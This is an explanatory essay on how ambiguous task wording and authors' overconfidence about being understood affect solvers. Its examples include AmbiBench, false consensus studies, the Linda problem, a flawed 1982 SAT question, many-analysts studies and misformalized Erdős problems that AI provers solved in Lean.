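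This does not refute the sceptic. A community has also done only finitely many sums, so the sceptic can ask whether all its members have meant quus. Kripke called the reply a "sceptical solution" because it gives up looking for a fact that makes someone mean plus. But a task's author doesn't need such a fact, because it is enough that solvers go on in the same way, as they do with addition.

Common usage does not settle the meaning of some other words. British statisticians use "average" for both the mean and the median, so an appeal to their practice gives two answers. Sometimes people all use a word the same way but have never had to apply it to a case like the present one. *Meaning and Rule-Following*, a philosophy handout, imagines a person who has applied the word "bos" to all and only cows, and then meets a purple cow for the first time. The person's past use of the word does not determine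 whether it applies. Lawyers regularly meet such cases. *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, 2008) describes American courts that reached opposite conclusions about whether fumes drifting inside a building are "pollution" under an insurance policy. The judges also disagreed about whether the wording was ambiguous.

### People and models choosing between two rules

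A language model has not grown up in a human community, so researchers could not assume that it would continue a set of examples as people do. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* with a benchmark called AmbiBench. The solver labels short sentences X or Y, and each sentence has two features that might determine the label. Suppose "The researcher is in the museum" is an X and "The bear is in the meadow" is a Y. The label could depend on whether the subject is human or whether the place is indoors.

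In the first experiment, solvers saw one example of each label and an instruction that either named the relevant feature or left it out. Without the name, solvers could only guess, and people were right about half the time on all but one task. When the label depended on whether the sentence contained a negation, people were right every time, although the examples supported a rule about proper nouns equally well. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation may be especially noticeable to people. The models' answers showed no bias toward negation. People's bias would have misled them if the author had meant proper nouns.

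When the instruction did name the feature, people scored perfectly on five of the six tasks. Two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. Both were large and trained with human feedback, and models that were smaller or trained without it did much worse.

The second experiment gave solvers up to 20 examples, showing the correct label after each. If the two features vary independently, the rules disagree on about half of new examples. The chance that both rules still fit after k examples is (1/2)^(k−1), which is 1 in 16 after five examples and 1 in 512 after ten. The best model, text-davinci-002, did significantly better than the human participants, though every model fell well short of an ideal reasoner. Tamkin and colleagues warned against calling the model's performance superhuman, since the participants were online workers who may have become tired or distracted.

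They also trained an older model, davinci, on 272 examples from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two. It caught up with text-davinci-002, but only if the training examples were ambiguous. Training on examples where only one feature varied made no difference. The model seems to have learned how to choose between rules from examples that fit more than one. All of these models are now obsolete, so the scores are only of historical interest.

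Examples worked quickly in AmbiBench because there were only two candidate rules and the researchers varied the features at random. An author writing a real task picks the examples by hand with one rule in mind, so they all fit that rule. They will exclude another rule only by luck if the author hasn't thought of it. The author who illustrated "average" with the values 1 to 5 chose numbers that have the same mean and median, and would have had to think of the median to choose better ones.

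### Why authors leave things out

Leaving things out is a normal part of competent communication. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice described principles that cooperative speakers follow and that their hearers expect them to follow. One of these, the maxim of quantity, is that speakers should give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more.

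An author who followed only the first part might never finish. They could expand "Report the average response time" by specifying the mean, the unit, the number of decimal places, the treatment of failed requests, and the use of ordinary decimal notation. Too much detail can also mislead because, as Grice noted, hearers may look for a point in surplus information. If an exam question says that a train is blue, some candidates will wonder what the colour has to do with the answer.

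The maxim affects solvers too. A solver who assumes the author is cooperative can reason that an author who wanted failed requests excluded would have said so. So when an author forgets to state a requirement, the omission gives the solver some evidence that there is none.

How much an author can safely omit depends on what solvers already know and how they will interpret the wording. The author has to estimate both, usually without asking anyone.

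### Expecting others to agree

People are poor at estimating how many others share their understanding of a word, even an ordinary noun. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,799 Americans online and gave each of them one target word, either an animal or a politician's name. Participants answered 36 questions twice, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, and guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer. They gave the same answer the second time in 88% of cases, but they often disagreed with each other. When the researchers grouped people with similar patterns of answers, the chance that two random participants belonged to the same group was between 14% and 70% for the animals and between 13% and 33% for the politicians.

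Participants expected about two-thirds of the others to agree with them. Their estimates hardly changed as actual agreement ranged from almost 0% to about 80%, and clearly rose only above that.

It can be reasonable to expect two-thirds of other people to share your answer. Suppose you know nothing about their opinions and consider every level of agreement equally likely. Your own answer is then a sample of one, and Bayes' rule gives an expected agreement of two-thirds. The psychologist Robyn Dawes defended such estimates on similar grounds in 1989. But an estimate that stays the same for nearly every question doesn't help an author identify which words readers may interpret differently.

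The study also has limited bearing on tasks, because two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still pick out the same birds as finches. "Count the finches" would then have one reading for both.

Solan and colleagues approached 120 people in a queue at a park concession stand and gave each of them one story about an insurance claim that depended on the meaning of a term. In one story, workers fell ill after inhaling contaminated sand, and the claim depended on whether "pollution" had caused the harm. In the other, blasting at a ski lodge shook a neighbour's house, and the claim depended on the meaning of "earth movement". For half the participants, a yes meant that the insurer would pay, and for the other half it meant that the insurer would not. This made no significant difference to the answers, so sympathy for either side does not explain them.

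| Story and answer | People giving it | Actual share | Average estimate of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution: yes | 27 | 45% | 60.5% |
| Pollution: no | 25 | 41.7% | 63.4% |
| Pollution: can't decide | 8 | 13.3% | 38.4% |
| Earth movement: yes | 24 | 40% | 67.4% |
| Earth movement: no | 24 | 40% | 63.1% |
| Earth movement: can't decide | 12 | 20% | 36.5% |

Of the 60 people who read about pollution, 54 were at least moderately confident in their answer. For both stories, the people who said yes and the people who said no each thought they were in the majority, though at most one group could be. Psychologists call this tendency to overestimate how many people share one's view false consensus bias. Solan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which students showed the bias even after researchers had explained it to them.

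Experience with legal language did not remove the bias. Of 33 judges who read the pollution story, only four said yes, and those four expected about 70% of judges to agree with them. In the earth-movement story, the 22 judges who said no estimated that 72.5% would agree with them, and 71% did. But the seven who said yes estimated 71%, and only 22.6% agreed with them. The majority may have been accurate only because everyone guessed about 70%.

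These participants were reading text they had not written. Their overconfidence suggests that authors will also misjudge their readers, but it cannot show whether writing a text, or knowing its answer, makes that misjudgment worse.

### Knowing what you meant

Elizabeth Newton studied people who did have something to convey, in research for a 1990 doctorate at Stanford. "Tappers" chose from a list of 25 well-known songs and knocked the rhythm on a table, while "listeners" tried to name the song. Chip and Dan Heath report, in a popular account reproduced in The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*, that listeners identified three of the 120 songs tapped (2.5%), while the tappers had predicted about 50%. Bernstein, Wilson and colleagues (2012) also say the tappers greatly overestimated their success.

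The usual explanation is that tappers hear the tune in their heads and cannot imagine the taps without it. This is called the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of ignoring what you know when judging what someone else will understand. Comparing predictions with results shows how large the error was, but doesn't isolate the cause. Tapping also removes far more information than an ordinary sentence does, so we can't infer much about written tasks from the size of the gap.

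*Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), by Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly, tested how well speakers judge whether they have been understood. According to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, 40 speakers each read 16 ambiguous sentences to a partner, trying to convey one meaning of each. In "Angela killed the man with the gun", for example, either Angela or the man could have the gun. The speakers knew the sentences were ambiguous, but they thought their partners had understood 72% of the time, when the true figure was 61%.

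The newspaper and the University of Chicago's news office both reported that when speakers thought they had succeeded, they were wrong 46% of the time, which is inconsistent with the other figures. The figures fit if speakers thought they had succeeded with 46% of the sentences their partners misunderstood, and thought they had failed with 12% of those their partners understood, since 0.39 × 0.46 + 0.61 × 0.88 is about 0.72. In that case, speakers who thought they had succeeded were wrong about a quarter of the time. The journalists seem to have swapped two conditional probabilities, which is easy to do when a sentence doesn't make clear what its percentages are percentages of.

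A solver's reaction may not alert the author either. In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, Lau and colleagues (2022) had 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers communicate phrases that each had four possible meanings. The listeners chose the right meaning 44% of the time, but the speakers believed the figure was 70% and the listeners believed it was 85%. When both members of a pair thought they had succeeded, they were wrong 48% of the time. The participants could not ask each other questions, so the experiment resembles a written exam more than a conversation. Even if questions were allowed, a candidate who felt sure of having understood would have little reason to ask.

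The illusion of understanding may be greatest when the solver and author have similar backgrounds. Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, found that Italian speakers overestimated their understanding of a speaker's intent more in Spanish than in Northern Jiangsu Chinese. By analogy, a solver from a neighbouring field, who recognises most of the vocabulary, might overestimate their understanding of a task more than a complete outsider would.

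In 1995, Keysar and Bridget Bly tested whether knowing a phrase's meaning makes that meaning look obvious. They used old idioms that had fallen out of use, such as "the goose hangs high", and taught some participants one meaning and others the opposite. Each group tended to think that a stranger who had never heard the idiom would take it in the sense they had just learned. Because the phrase was the same for everyone, the difference came from what the participants knew, which makes this the most direct test of the idea among the experiments described here. Read the Sequences, a collection of essays on reasoning, cites the study as evidence that words are more ambiguous than people think.

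Knowing the intended meaning explains only part of the speakers' overconfidence. Keysar and Henly also told 37 other people the intended meanings and then played them recordings of the speakers. If the curse of knowledge were the only cause, these overhearers should have been as overconfident as the speakers, but they thought the listeners had understood only 56% of the time. Keysar suggested that the effort of speaking leaves less attention for judging its effect, and that speakers give themselves credit for pauses and stresses that listeners may not notice. Writers may do something similar. Lau and colleagues mention research on people who wrote sarcastic emails and "heard" the sarcasm when they judged how clear the message was.

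Both findings suggest that rereading is a poor way for authors to check a task. How people read a statement depends on their background, and the author's background includes the intended answer. An author who uses "average" to mean the mean will find the word clear, even if half the solvers would compute the median. The author also remembers why they chose each word. A solver who has not seen the answer does not have this handicap. None of these experiments asked authors to reread their own tasks, so the weakness of rereading is an inference from them, though a well-supported one.

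In one experiment, the researchers' test items were less clear than they had intended. *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation* (Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version of the insurance study, with 1,380 participants. The researchers wrote 46 scenarios in three versions each: one they thought the policy plainly covered, one they thought it plainly did not, and one open to dispute. One policy covered "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph". In the disputed version, the wind drove waves into the house, and the waves damaged the roof. On the disputed cases, participants overestimated the share of people who agreed with them by an average of 15 percentage points.

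The supposedly plain cases also divided people. Participants said yes to 89% of the claims that the researchers considered covered, but no to only 72% of those they considered not covered. The researchers say this difference is consistent with a bias against answering no in the cases they considered not covered, so the wording may not be the only cause. But in a few scenarios, including one about escaping water and one about identity theft, the answers were much the same in all three versions. Waldon and colleagues concluded that they had probably shown some false consensus bias themselves when writing the items.

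## Mistake or different reading: evidence from human solvers

Suppose a solver is asked to "Report the average response time" and answers 3, but the answer key has 20. The solver may have computed the median, or may have picked the middle number on the list because it looked typical. Only the first is a different reading of the task, and the grader can't tell from the answer which one happened. Waldon and colleagues had the same difficulty with the unexpected answers in their insurance study.

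One way to tell a mistake from a different reading, as with the probability puzzles, is to restate the question so that only one reading is left, and ask again. If the unexpected answers persist, either solvers are making a mistake or the new wording is ambiguous too. This is a better test than looking for a reading that would make the answer correct, because a determined defender can find one for almost any answer, and the solver may never have had it in mind. Psychologists have been applying the restatement test to one short question for more than forty years.

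### The Linda problem

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second option.

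Probability theory rules this out, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If five out of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, at most five can be feminist bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman call this the conjunction rule, and breaking it in a direct comparison the conjunction fallacy. They argue that people judge by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller. Training made little difference at first. When solvers ranked eight statements about Linda, 85% of a group of doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability and decision theory made the same error, compared with 89% of beginners.

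The students might have been answering a different question, though. Next to the longer option, "Linda is a bank teller" could suggest a bank teller who is not a feminist, just as "coffee" on a menu that also lists "coffee with milk" suggests black coffee. On that reading, if four of the five bank tellers are feminists, the students are comparing four feminist bank tellers with one who is not, and their answer is right.

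To discourage this reading, Tversky and Kahneman asked another group to rate the probability of each statement on a scale from 1 to 9, which gives people less reason to contrast the two. The result hardly changed. They then reworded the shorter statement to describe Linda as a bank teller "whether or not" she was an active feminist. Now 57% rated the conjunction higher and 16% rated it lower. The rest must have rated the two equally, which the conjunction rule allows.

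Even this restatement affected the ratings. Separate groups rated the plain statement 3.3 on average, the "whether or not" version 3.9 and the conjunction 4.5. The first two describe the same women, but mentioning feminism made the description fit Linda better. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that some people took "whether or not" to hint at a weak leaning towards feminism.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, thought the main trouble was the word "probable", which in everyday use can also mean "plausible" or "credible". The description of Linda is irrelevant to anyone who just applies the conjunction rule. Grice said hearers assume that a speaker is being cooperative, and a solver who assumes this will look for a sense of "probable" that makes the description relevant, such as "credible", since "feminist bank teller" is the more credible story.

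Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students in Munich to rank the statements and then to explain "probability", as used in the problem, to an imaginary person who didn't know the word. Fifteen students broke the conjunction rule. The researchers counted only seven of the students' 39 paraphrases as mathematical, and 12 of the 15 who broke the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The students paraphrased the word after ranking the statements, so they may have been describing how they ranked them rather than how they first understood the word. The answer can also still be a mistake under a non-mathematical meaning. The most common paraphrase was "possibility", and it can't be possible for Linda to be a feminist bank teller unless it is possible for her to be a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman had already pointed out that the conjunction rule also holds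 in the formal theory of possibility.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer's other experiments changed the task itself. In one, students first rated how typical Linda was of each group. This gave the description a purpose. It also made "probable" in the next question less likely to mean "typical", because that question would then have asked for the same judgment again. In another experiment, students estimated how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers.

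| Version of the Linda problem | Experimenters | People | Share breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of two statements | Tversky and Kahneman | 142 | 85% |
| Rate both statements | Tversky and Kahneman | 119 | 82% |
| Rate both, with "whether or not" | Tversky and Kahneman | 75 | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on | Tversky and Kahneman | 60 | 56% |
| Rate both (graduates with statistics courses) | Tversky and Kahneman | 64 | 36% |
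| Rank by probability | Hertwig and Gigerenzer | 24 | 88% |
| Rank by probability after rating typicality | Hertwig and Gigerenzer | 22 | 59% |
| Estimate the probability for one woman picked from 200 | Hertwig and Gigerenzer | 24 | 67% |
| Estimate how many of 200 women | Hertwig and Gigerenzer | 23 | 13% |

The last two rows are the most informative pair, because both groups read about the same 200 women and gave numerical estimates. Replacing "probability" with a count cut the errors from 67% to 13%. Tversky and Kahneman had seen a similar drop in another problem, but they thought it happened because mentioning a number of individuals helps people see that one group lies inside the other. In response, Hertwig and Gigerenzer left out the 200 and asked how many "of these women" were bank tellers, and only 16% of people broke the rule.

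Their result favours the wording explanation, but it doesn't exclude the other one. "How many of these women are bank tellers?" is clearer than a question about probability, but it may also be easier, since it prompts the solver to think about a group and count. A restatement that removes errors may have corrected a misreading or given a hint. An experimenter can tell which happened only by using a restatement that clarifies the question without making it easier.

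### Closing off one reading at a time

Later experimenters tried to do this for each disputed word. The review chapter *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* sorts the possible misreadings into three groups and describes a remedy for each.

Some solvers may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not active in the feminist movement. To test this, experimenters can add a third option, "Linda is a bank teller and is not active in the feminist movement." Solvers then have no reason to read the plain statement that way, since the list would contain the same option twice. With the third option added, fewer people committed the conjunction fallacy, but it remained common.

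Researchers can avoid the ambiguity of "probable" by asking people to bet instead. Anyone who wants to win should bet on the likelier event, whatever they think "probable" means. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine betting for a $10 prize, 56% still chose the conjunction. In *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, Sides, Osherson and colleagues combined betting with statements that could only be read as conjunctions. They found the fallacy as often with betting instructions as with ordinary probability ones.

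The third word is "and", which Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008) argued is also ambiguous in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*. A host who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party means everyone in either group, not only the colleagues who are also friends. Read the same way, "bank tellers and feminists" does describe more people than "bank tellers". Bonini, Tentori and Osherson (2004), in *A different conjunction fallacy*, had already tried to exclude this reading. They offered bets in a form that discouraged people from taking the shorter statement to exclude the second event, and told participants that a bet on the conjunction would pay only if both events happened. Participants still frequently violated the conjunction rule.

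In 2021, Leung, Wong and colleagues published a replication with 1,032 participants that compared "and" with "and are", which is harder to apply to people who belong to only one of the groups. They found the effect for Linda but no support for the idea that ambiguity produces it.

Defenders of the solvers can keep looking for a reading that makes the answer correct, and sometimes they find one. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered $25 to anyone whose chosen sequence appeared during 20 rolls. The options included RGRRR and GRGRRR. The second is the first with a G in front, so it can't appear unless the first does. But 65% of the students playing for real money chose GRGRRR.

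Hertwig and Gigerenzer cite a suggestion that these students were betting on the number of each colour and ignoring the order. Five rolls give one green and four reds with probability 5 × (2/3) × (1/3)⁴, or about 0.041. Six rolls give two greens and four reds with probability 15 × (2/3)² × (1/3)⁴, or about 0.082. On that reading, the longer option is the better bet. But the reading is strained, because the instructions specified a sequence on successive rolls. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 other students the arguments for each option, 76% accepted the correct one.

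An experimenter can also ask solvers afterwards what they took the question to mean. Tversky and Kahneman gave doctors lists of symptoms that a patient might have, such as partial paralysis alone and partial paralysis with shortness of breath. On average, 91% of the doctors ranked an unlikely symptom as less likely than a combination that included it. This ranking would have been defensible if they had assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one, but when asked later, 60 out of 62 said they had not.

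Tversky and Kahneman proposed another test: explain the right answer and see how people respond. They call an answer a fallacy if most of the people who gave it then agree that they made a real error and should have known better. People who misread the question are more likely to say that they knew the answer all along. A group of 24 doctors who discussed their own rankings did not defend them, and most seemed surprised and dismayed. The test depends on people answering candidly, and some replies are hard to classify, such as that of a student who accepted the conjunction rule and added, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

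The best account of the Linda problem is that some people choose the conjunction because they reason badly and others because they read the question differently. Clearer versions substantially reduced the rate at which people chose it, so the original wording exaggerated how many people reason badly. But a good many people still choose the conjunction when the question leaves no reasonable alternative reading. These results don't give a single percentage for each cause, because each rewording changed the task's difficulty as well as its clarity. An individual's answer to the original version is very weak evidence of which cause produced it.

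### A circle rolling round another circle

The people who set the question in the Linda experiments knew the right answer, but those who set a 1982 question on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, did not. The question showed a small circle A touching a larger circle B, with A's radius a third of B's. Candidates had to say how many revolutions A makes as it rolls around B before its centre first returns to its starting point. According to a forum thread, *The SAT Question Everyone Got Wrong* (2023), the options were 3/2, 3, 6, 9/2 and 9. The intended answer was 3.

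The reasoning behind 3 is that B's circumference is three times A's, so A must turn three times to cover it. This would be correct if A rolled along a straight line of the same length. But A also goes round a circle, and that adds a turn. Even if A slid round B without rolling, so that the same point of A always touched B, an arrow painted on A would make one full turn on the page.

If A has radius r and B has radius 3r, A's centre stays 4r from B's centre, so it travels 2π × 4r = 8πr. A circle that rolls without slipping turns through an angle equal to the distance its centre travels divided by its radius. Here that is 8π radians, or four full turns. A contributor to the Physics Forums thread *Why does a coin take 2 full rotations around another coin?* derives the general formula for the number of turns, 1 + R/r, when a circle of radius r rolls around one of radius R. A coin rolling around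 an equal coin therefore turns twice, which anyone can check on a table.

The correct answer, 4, was not among the options, and Scientific American's *The SAT Problem That Everybody Got Wrong* reports that the mistake led to 300,000 exams being rescored.

A second problem with the question is that "revolution" can also mean a trip around something else. Astronomers say that the Earth rotates on its axis and revolves around the Sun. In that sense, A's centre returns to its starting point after exactly one revolution, so the answer is 1. A candidate could reasonably reject this reading, since it makes the question trivial and 1 is not an option. But 4 was not an option either, so the options were a poor guide to what the question meant.

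The answer 3 is even correct for a different question, which is how many turns A makes relative to the line between the two centres. An observer at the centre of B who kept turning to face A would see three turns. Very few candidates can have meant this. In Coconote's *Lessons from the SAT Circle Problem*, a transcript of a video about the question, the presenter admits that 3 was his or her first guess and starts to explain it by the circumferences.

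Restating the question would separate these cases. Suppose the exam had asked, "How many full turns does an arrow painted on circle A make, as seen on the page?" Someone who answered 1 because they used the astronomical sense would answer 4, and someone who relied on the circumferences would still answer 3. The 1982 answer sheets can't show the difference. A candidate who worked out 4, didn't find it among the options and marked 3 as the closest left the same mark as one who never noticed the extra turn.

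### Twenty-nine teams and one dataset

A reader can settle the SAT question with two coins, but researchers usually don't know the answers to the questions they study, so they can only compare one solver's answer with another's.

In a study published in 2018, Silberzahn, Uhlmann, Nosek and colleagues gave 29 teams of researchers the same dataset and asked them all whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The teams reported their results as odds ratios, where 1 means that both groups have the same odds of a red card. Their estimates ranged from 0.89, slightly lower odds for darker-skinned players, to 2.93, almost three times the odds, with a median of 1.31. Twenty of the 29 teams found a statistically significant difference against darker-skinned players.

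Many readers took this as a warning about how much a result depends on who analyses the data. Silberzahn and Uhlmann had themselves written in 2015 that "taking any single analysis seriously could be a mistake". Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) quote this remark in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, but argue that the results varied mainly because the research question was unclear and the teams interpreted it differently. When they reanalysed the data with a precise definition of what they wanted to estimate, the results stayed within a narrow range.

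Two sound analyses can disagree, as an invented example shows. Suppose defenders get 10 red cards per 1,000 games and forwards get 5, regardless of skin tone. Darker-skinned players play 800 games in defence and 200 as forwards, while lighter-skinned players play 200 in defence and 800 as forwards. The darker-skinned players then get 8 + 1 = 9 red cards and the lighter-skinned players get 2 + 4 = 6.

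One team interprets the question as whether darker-skinned players get more red cards, and reports that they get them at one and a half times the rate of lighter-skinned players. Another interprets it as whether referees treat similar players differently by skin tone, so it compares defenders with defenders and forwards with forwards, and finds no difference. Neither team has made a mistake, and averaging their results would not answer either question.

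Analysts who read a question the same way can still analyze the data differently. Two teams may both want to know whether referees treat similar players differently, but use different statistical models or deal differently with players whose skin tone is hard to judge from a photograph. If they then disagree, a clearer question won't help. Auspurg and Brüderl's reanalysis is good evidence that the question mattered, but two colleagues with a shared view of sound method would probably produce a narrower range of results than 29 separate teams, however the question was worded. A stronger test would be to give the precise question to 29 new teams.

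*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Auer and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence against unclear questions as the general explanation. In the study, 73 teams tested the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies, and their results again diverged widely. The organisers recorded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but those decisions left more than 95% of the variation in the numerical results unexplained. If teams had read the hypothesis differently, their decisions would presumably have reflected this at least partly. The hypothesis is still ambiguous, though, because "immigration" can mean how many immigrants live in a country or how many have recently arrived.

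The largest project of this kind so far is *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026). Its organisers drew a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 and chose one claim from each. At least five analysts reanalysed the data behind each claim, and other researchers assessed whether each reanalysis was statistically appropriate. That assessment helps identify mistakes, but it can't by itself detect a different reading, since both teams' analyses in the football example would pass.

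### When independent solvers agree

If disagreement can come from the question, agreement might seem to show that the question is clear and the answer right. Engineers have relied on a version of this idea since 1978 in a method called N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run together, and the system uses the majority result. The method was expensive, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply.

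The hope is that different programmers make different mistakes. Suppose each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000. If the failures are independent, two or more programs fail on only about three inputs in a million, and the majority is right on all the others.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. The engineer Jack Ganssle recounts that programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions from one specification, and that each version went through a million automated tests. Each version was very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

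Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later traced the faults in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. They found that some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, apparently because some parts of the problem were harder than others. Other programmers had made quite different errors that happened to cause failures on the same unusual inputs.

These shared failures could have happened even if every programmer had understood the specification correctly. An ambiguous specification adds another way to fail together, because programmers with similar training may all choose a reading the customer didn't want. A majority vote would then confirm their choice. So if five solvers agree on an answer, they may have found the only reasonable reading, or they may share a reading habit that the problem's author doesn't have. The same applies to AI models trained on similar text.

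Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, objecting among other things that the programmers had not followed the method's full development procedure. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some critics had misdescribed their work. They had limited their original conclusion to "the particular problem that was programmed for this experiment", so the experiment doesn't show how often programmers fail together on other problems.

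It doesn't show that voting is useless either. In the example with three programs, suppose that a tenth of each program's failures occur on inputs where all three fail. The vote then goes wrong on at least one input in 10,000. It fails up to ten times less often than a single program, but more than thirty times as often as the three in a million expected if the failures were independent.

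## Turning an informal question into a formal statement

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems. Part of one concerns a set A of positive integers and the set A + A of all sums of two members of A. If A + A has positive density, can you always split A into two parts, A₁ and A₂, so that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ both have positive density too? Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems on a website, lists this one as number 741.

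The density of a set is, roughly, the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. More precisely, it is the value that the set's share of the numbers from 1 to N approaches as N grows. For some sets, the share never settles on one value. For numbers whose first digit is 1, it climbs to about 5/9 at N = 199, 1,999 and 19,999, and falls to 1/9 at 999, 9,999 and 99,999. This set has an upper density of 5/9 and a lower density of 1/9, but no exact density. "Positive density" in problem 741 could mean positive upper density, positive lower density or positive exact density.

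*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that an AI agent disproved the exact-density reading and proved the upper-density one, while the lower-density one remains open. The two results are compatible. The disproof means that for some set A, the sums A + A have positive exact density, but no split of A gives two parts whose sums both do. The proof means that some split of the same A gives two parts whose sums both have positive upper density. For at least one of those parts, the share of integers up to N that are sums must therefore keep oscillating as N grows.

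The number of problems the agent has solved also depends on how they are read. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the agent's developers at Google DeepMind announced that it had resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom trace the nine results to seven problems and consider only four of those unambiguously resolved.

The agent wrote its proofs in Lean, a proof assistant in which mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, with almost no room for an error in the reasoning. But the kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement. If Erdős meant lower density but somebody typed the definition of upper density, the kernel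 will still accept a valid proof about upper density. A formal statement that does not capture the intended question is called a misformalization.

### Two versions of problem 124

In November 2025, Aristotle, a Lean-based AI system from the company Harmonic, solved a problem that had been open for almost 30 years. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a forum thread that Nguyễn (2025) started, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm that the statement was correct before everyone got carried away. Bloom confirmed that the proof answered a question Erdős had asked in at least one place. But Erdős had asked two versions, and Aristotle had solved the easier one. The harder version came from a 1996 paper with three co-authors, and the proof did not seem to apply to it.

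Both versions start with some bases d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Listing all the powers of these bases in order gives 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on, with a 1 for each base. In the easier version, the question is whether every large enough number is a sum of different entries in the list. The question is the same in the harder version, but the list omits the small powers, including the 1s, and the bases have no common factor.

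The easier version has a short proof. Let x be the next entry in the list, and let T be the total of all the entries before it. For each base d, the powers below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these bounds over all the bases shows that T is at least x − 1. So if the earlier entries can make every number up to T, including x extends the range to T + x without a gap. The list starts with 1, so every positive integer is reachable, but the argument fails at the first step if the 1s are removed.

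Bloom speculated that Erdős had the harder version in mind and miswrote it in two problem collections in 1997. The evidence is mixed. If Erdős had known how easy the other version was, the 1996 paper would probably have mentioned it, but it didn't. The 1997 wording may be a misstatement or a sincere question whose easy answer nobody noticed.

The Lean statement also had its own flaw, an extra hypothesis that nobody had intended. The statement came from a public collection of formalized problems maintained by Google DeepMind, and the paper about that collection, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), acknowledges the error. An extra hypothesis makes a theorem weaker, but Aristotle's proof happened not to use this one.

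### Repairing the question before answering it

In problem 728, the literal text was so easy to satisfy that people had to work out what Erdős meant. The problem concerns factorials, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and "x | y" means that x divides y exactly. It asks how far a + b can exceed n if a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!. The first formal version was:

For all ε > 0 and C > 0, there are positive integers a, b and n with a > εn, b > εn,
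a! b! | n! (a + b − n)! and a + b > n + C log n.

If ε is less than 1, you can simply set b = n. Then n! (a + b − n)! becomes n! a!, which equals a! b!, so the division is exact. Any a larger than both εn and C log n meets the other conditions. The corrected version in *Formal Conjectures* is:

For all sufficiently small ε > 0, all C > 0 and all C′ > C, there are positive integers a, b and n with a > εn, b > εn, a! b! | n! (a + b − n)! and n + C log n < a + b < n + C′ log n.

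The new upper limit blocks the shortcut for large n. With b = n, the sum a + b exceeds n by a, which is more than εn, and εn eventually outgrows C′ log n.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how this question was settled on Bloom's website. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto, a student, announced a proof that Aristotle had produced from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The wording on the site was still vague, and nobody was sure whether the proof answered the question Erdős had meant. Forum members agreed to treat it as a partial result and identified the version that should count as the problem. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version, and by 6 January Aristotle had produced a formal proof.

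The theorem is that for any 0 < C₁ < C₂ and 0 < ε < 1/2, infinitely many triples satisfy the divisibility condition with a and b between εn and (1 − ε)n, and a + b − n between C₁ log n and C₂ log n. Keeping a and b below (1 − ε)n is a second way to exclude b = n. The theorem meets both conditions, so it doesn't matter which repair Erdős would have preferred.

Sothanaphan calls this the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by AI without human help. That is a fair description of the proof, but people had to discuss how the question should be worded. If they had accepted the looser wording, the first proof would have counted as a full solution.

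Problem 978 became clearer because people tried to formalize it. It concerns a polynomial f of degree k that has whole-number coefficients and cannot be factored. The problem originally asked whether f(n) is "(k − 2)-power-free" for infinitely many n, meaning that f(n) is not divisible by p^(k−2) for any prime p.

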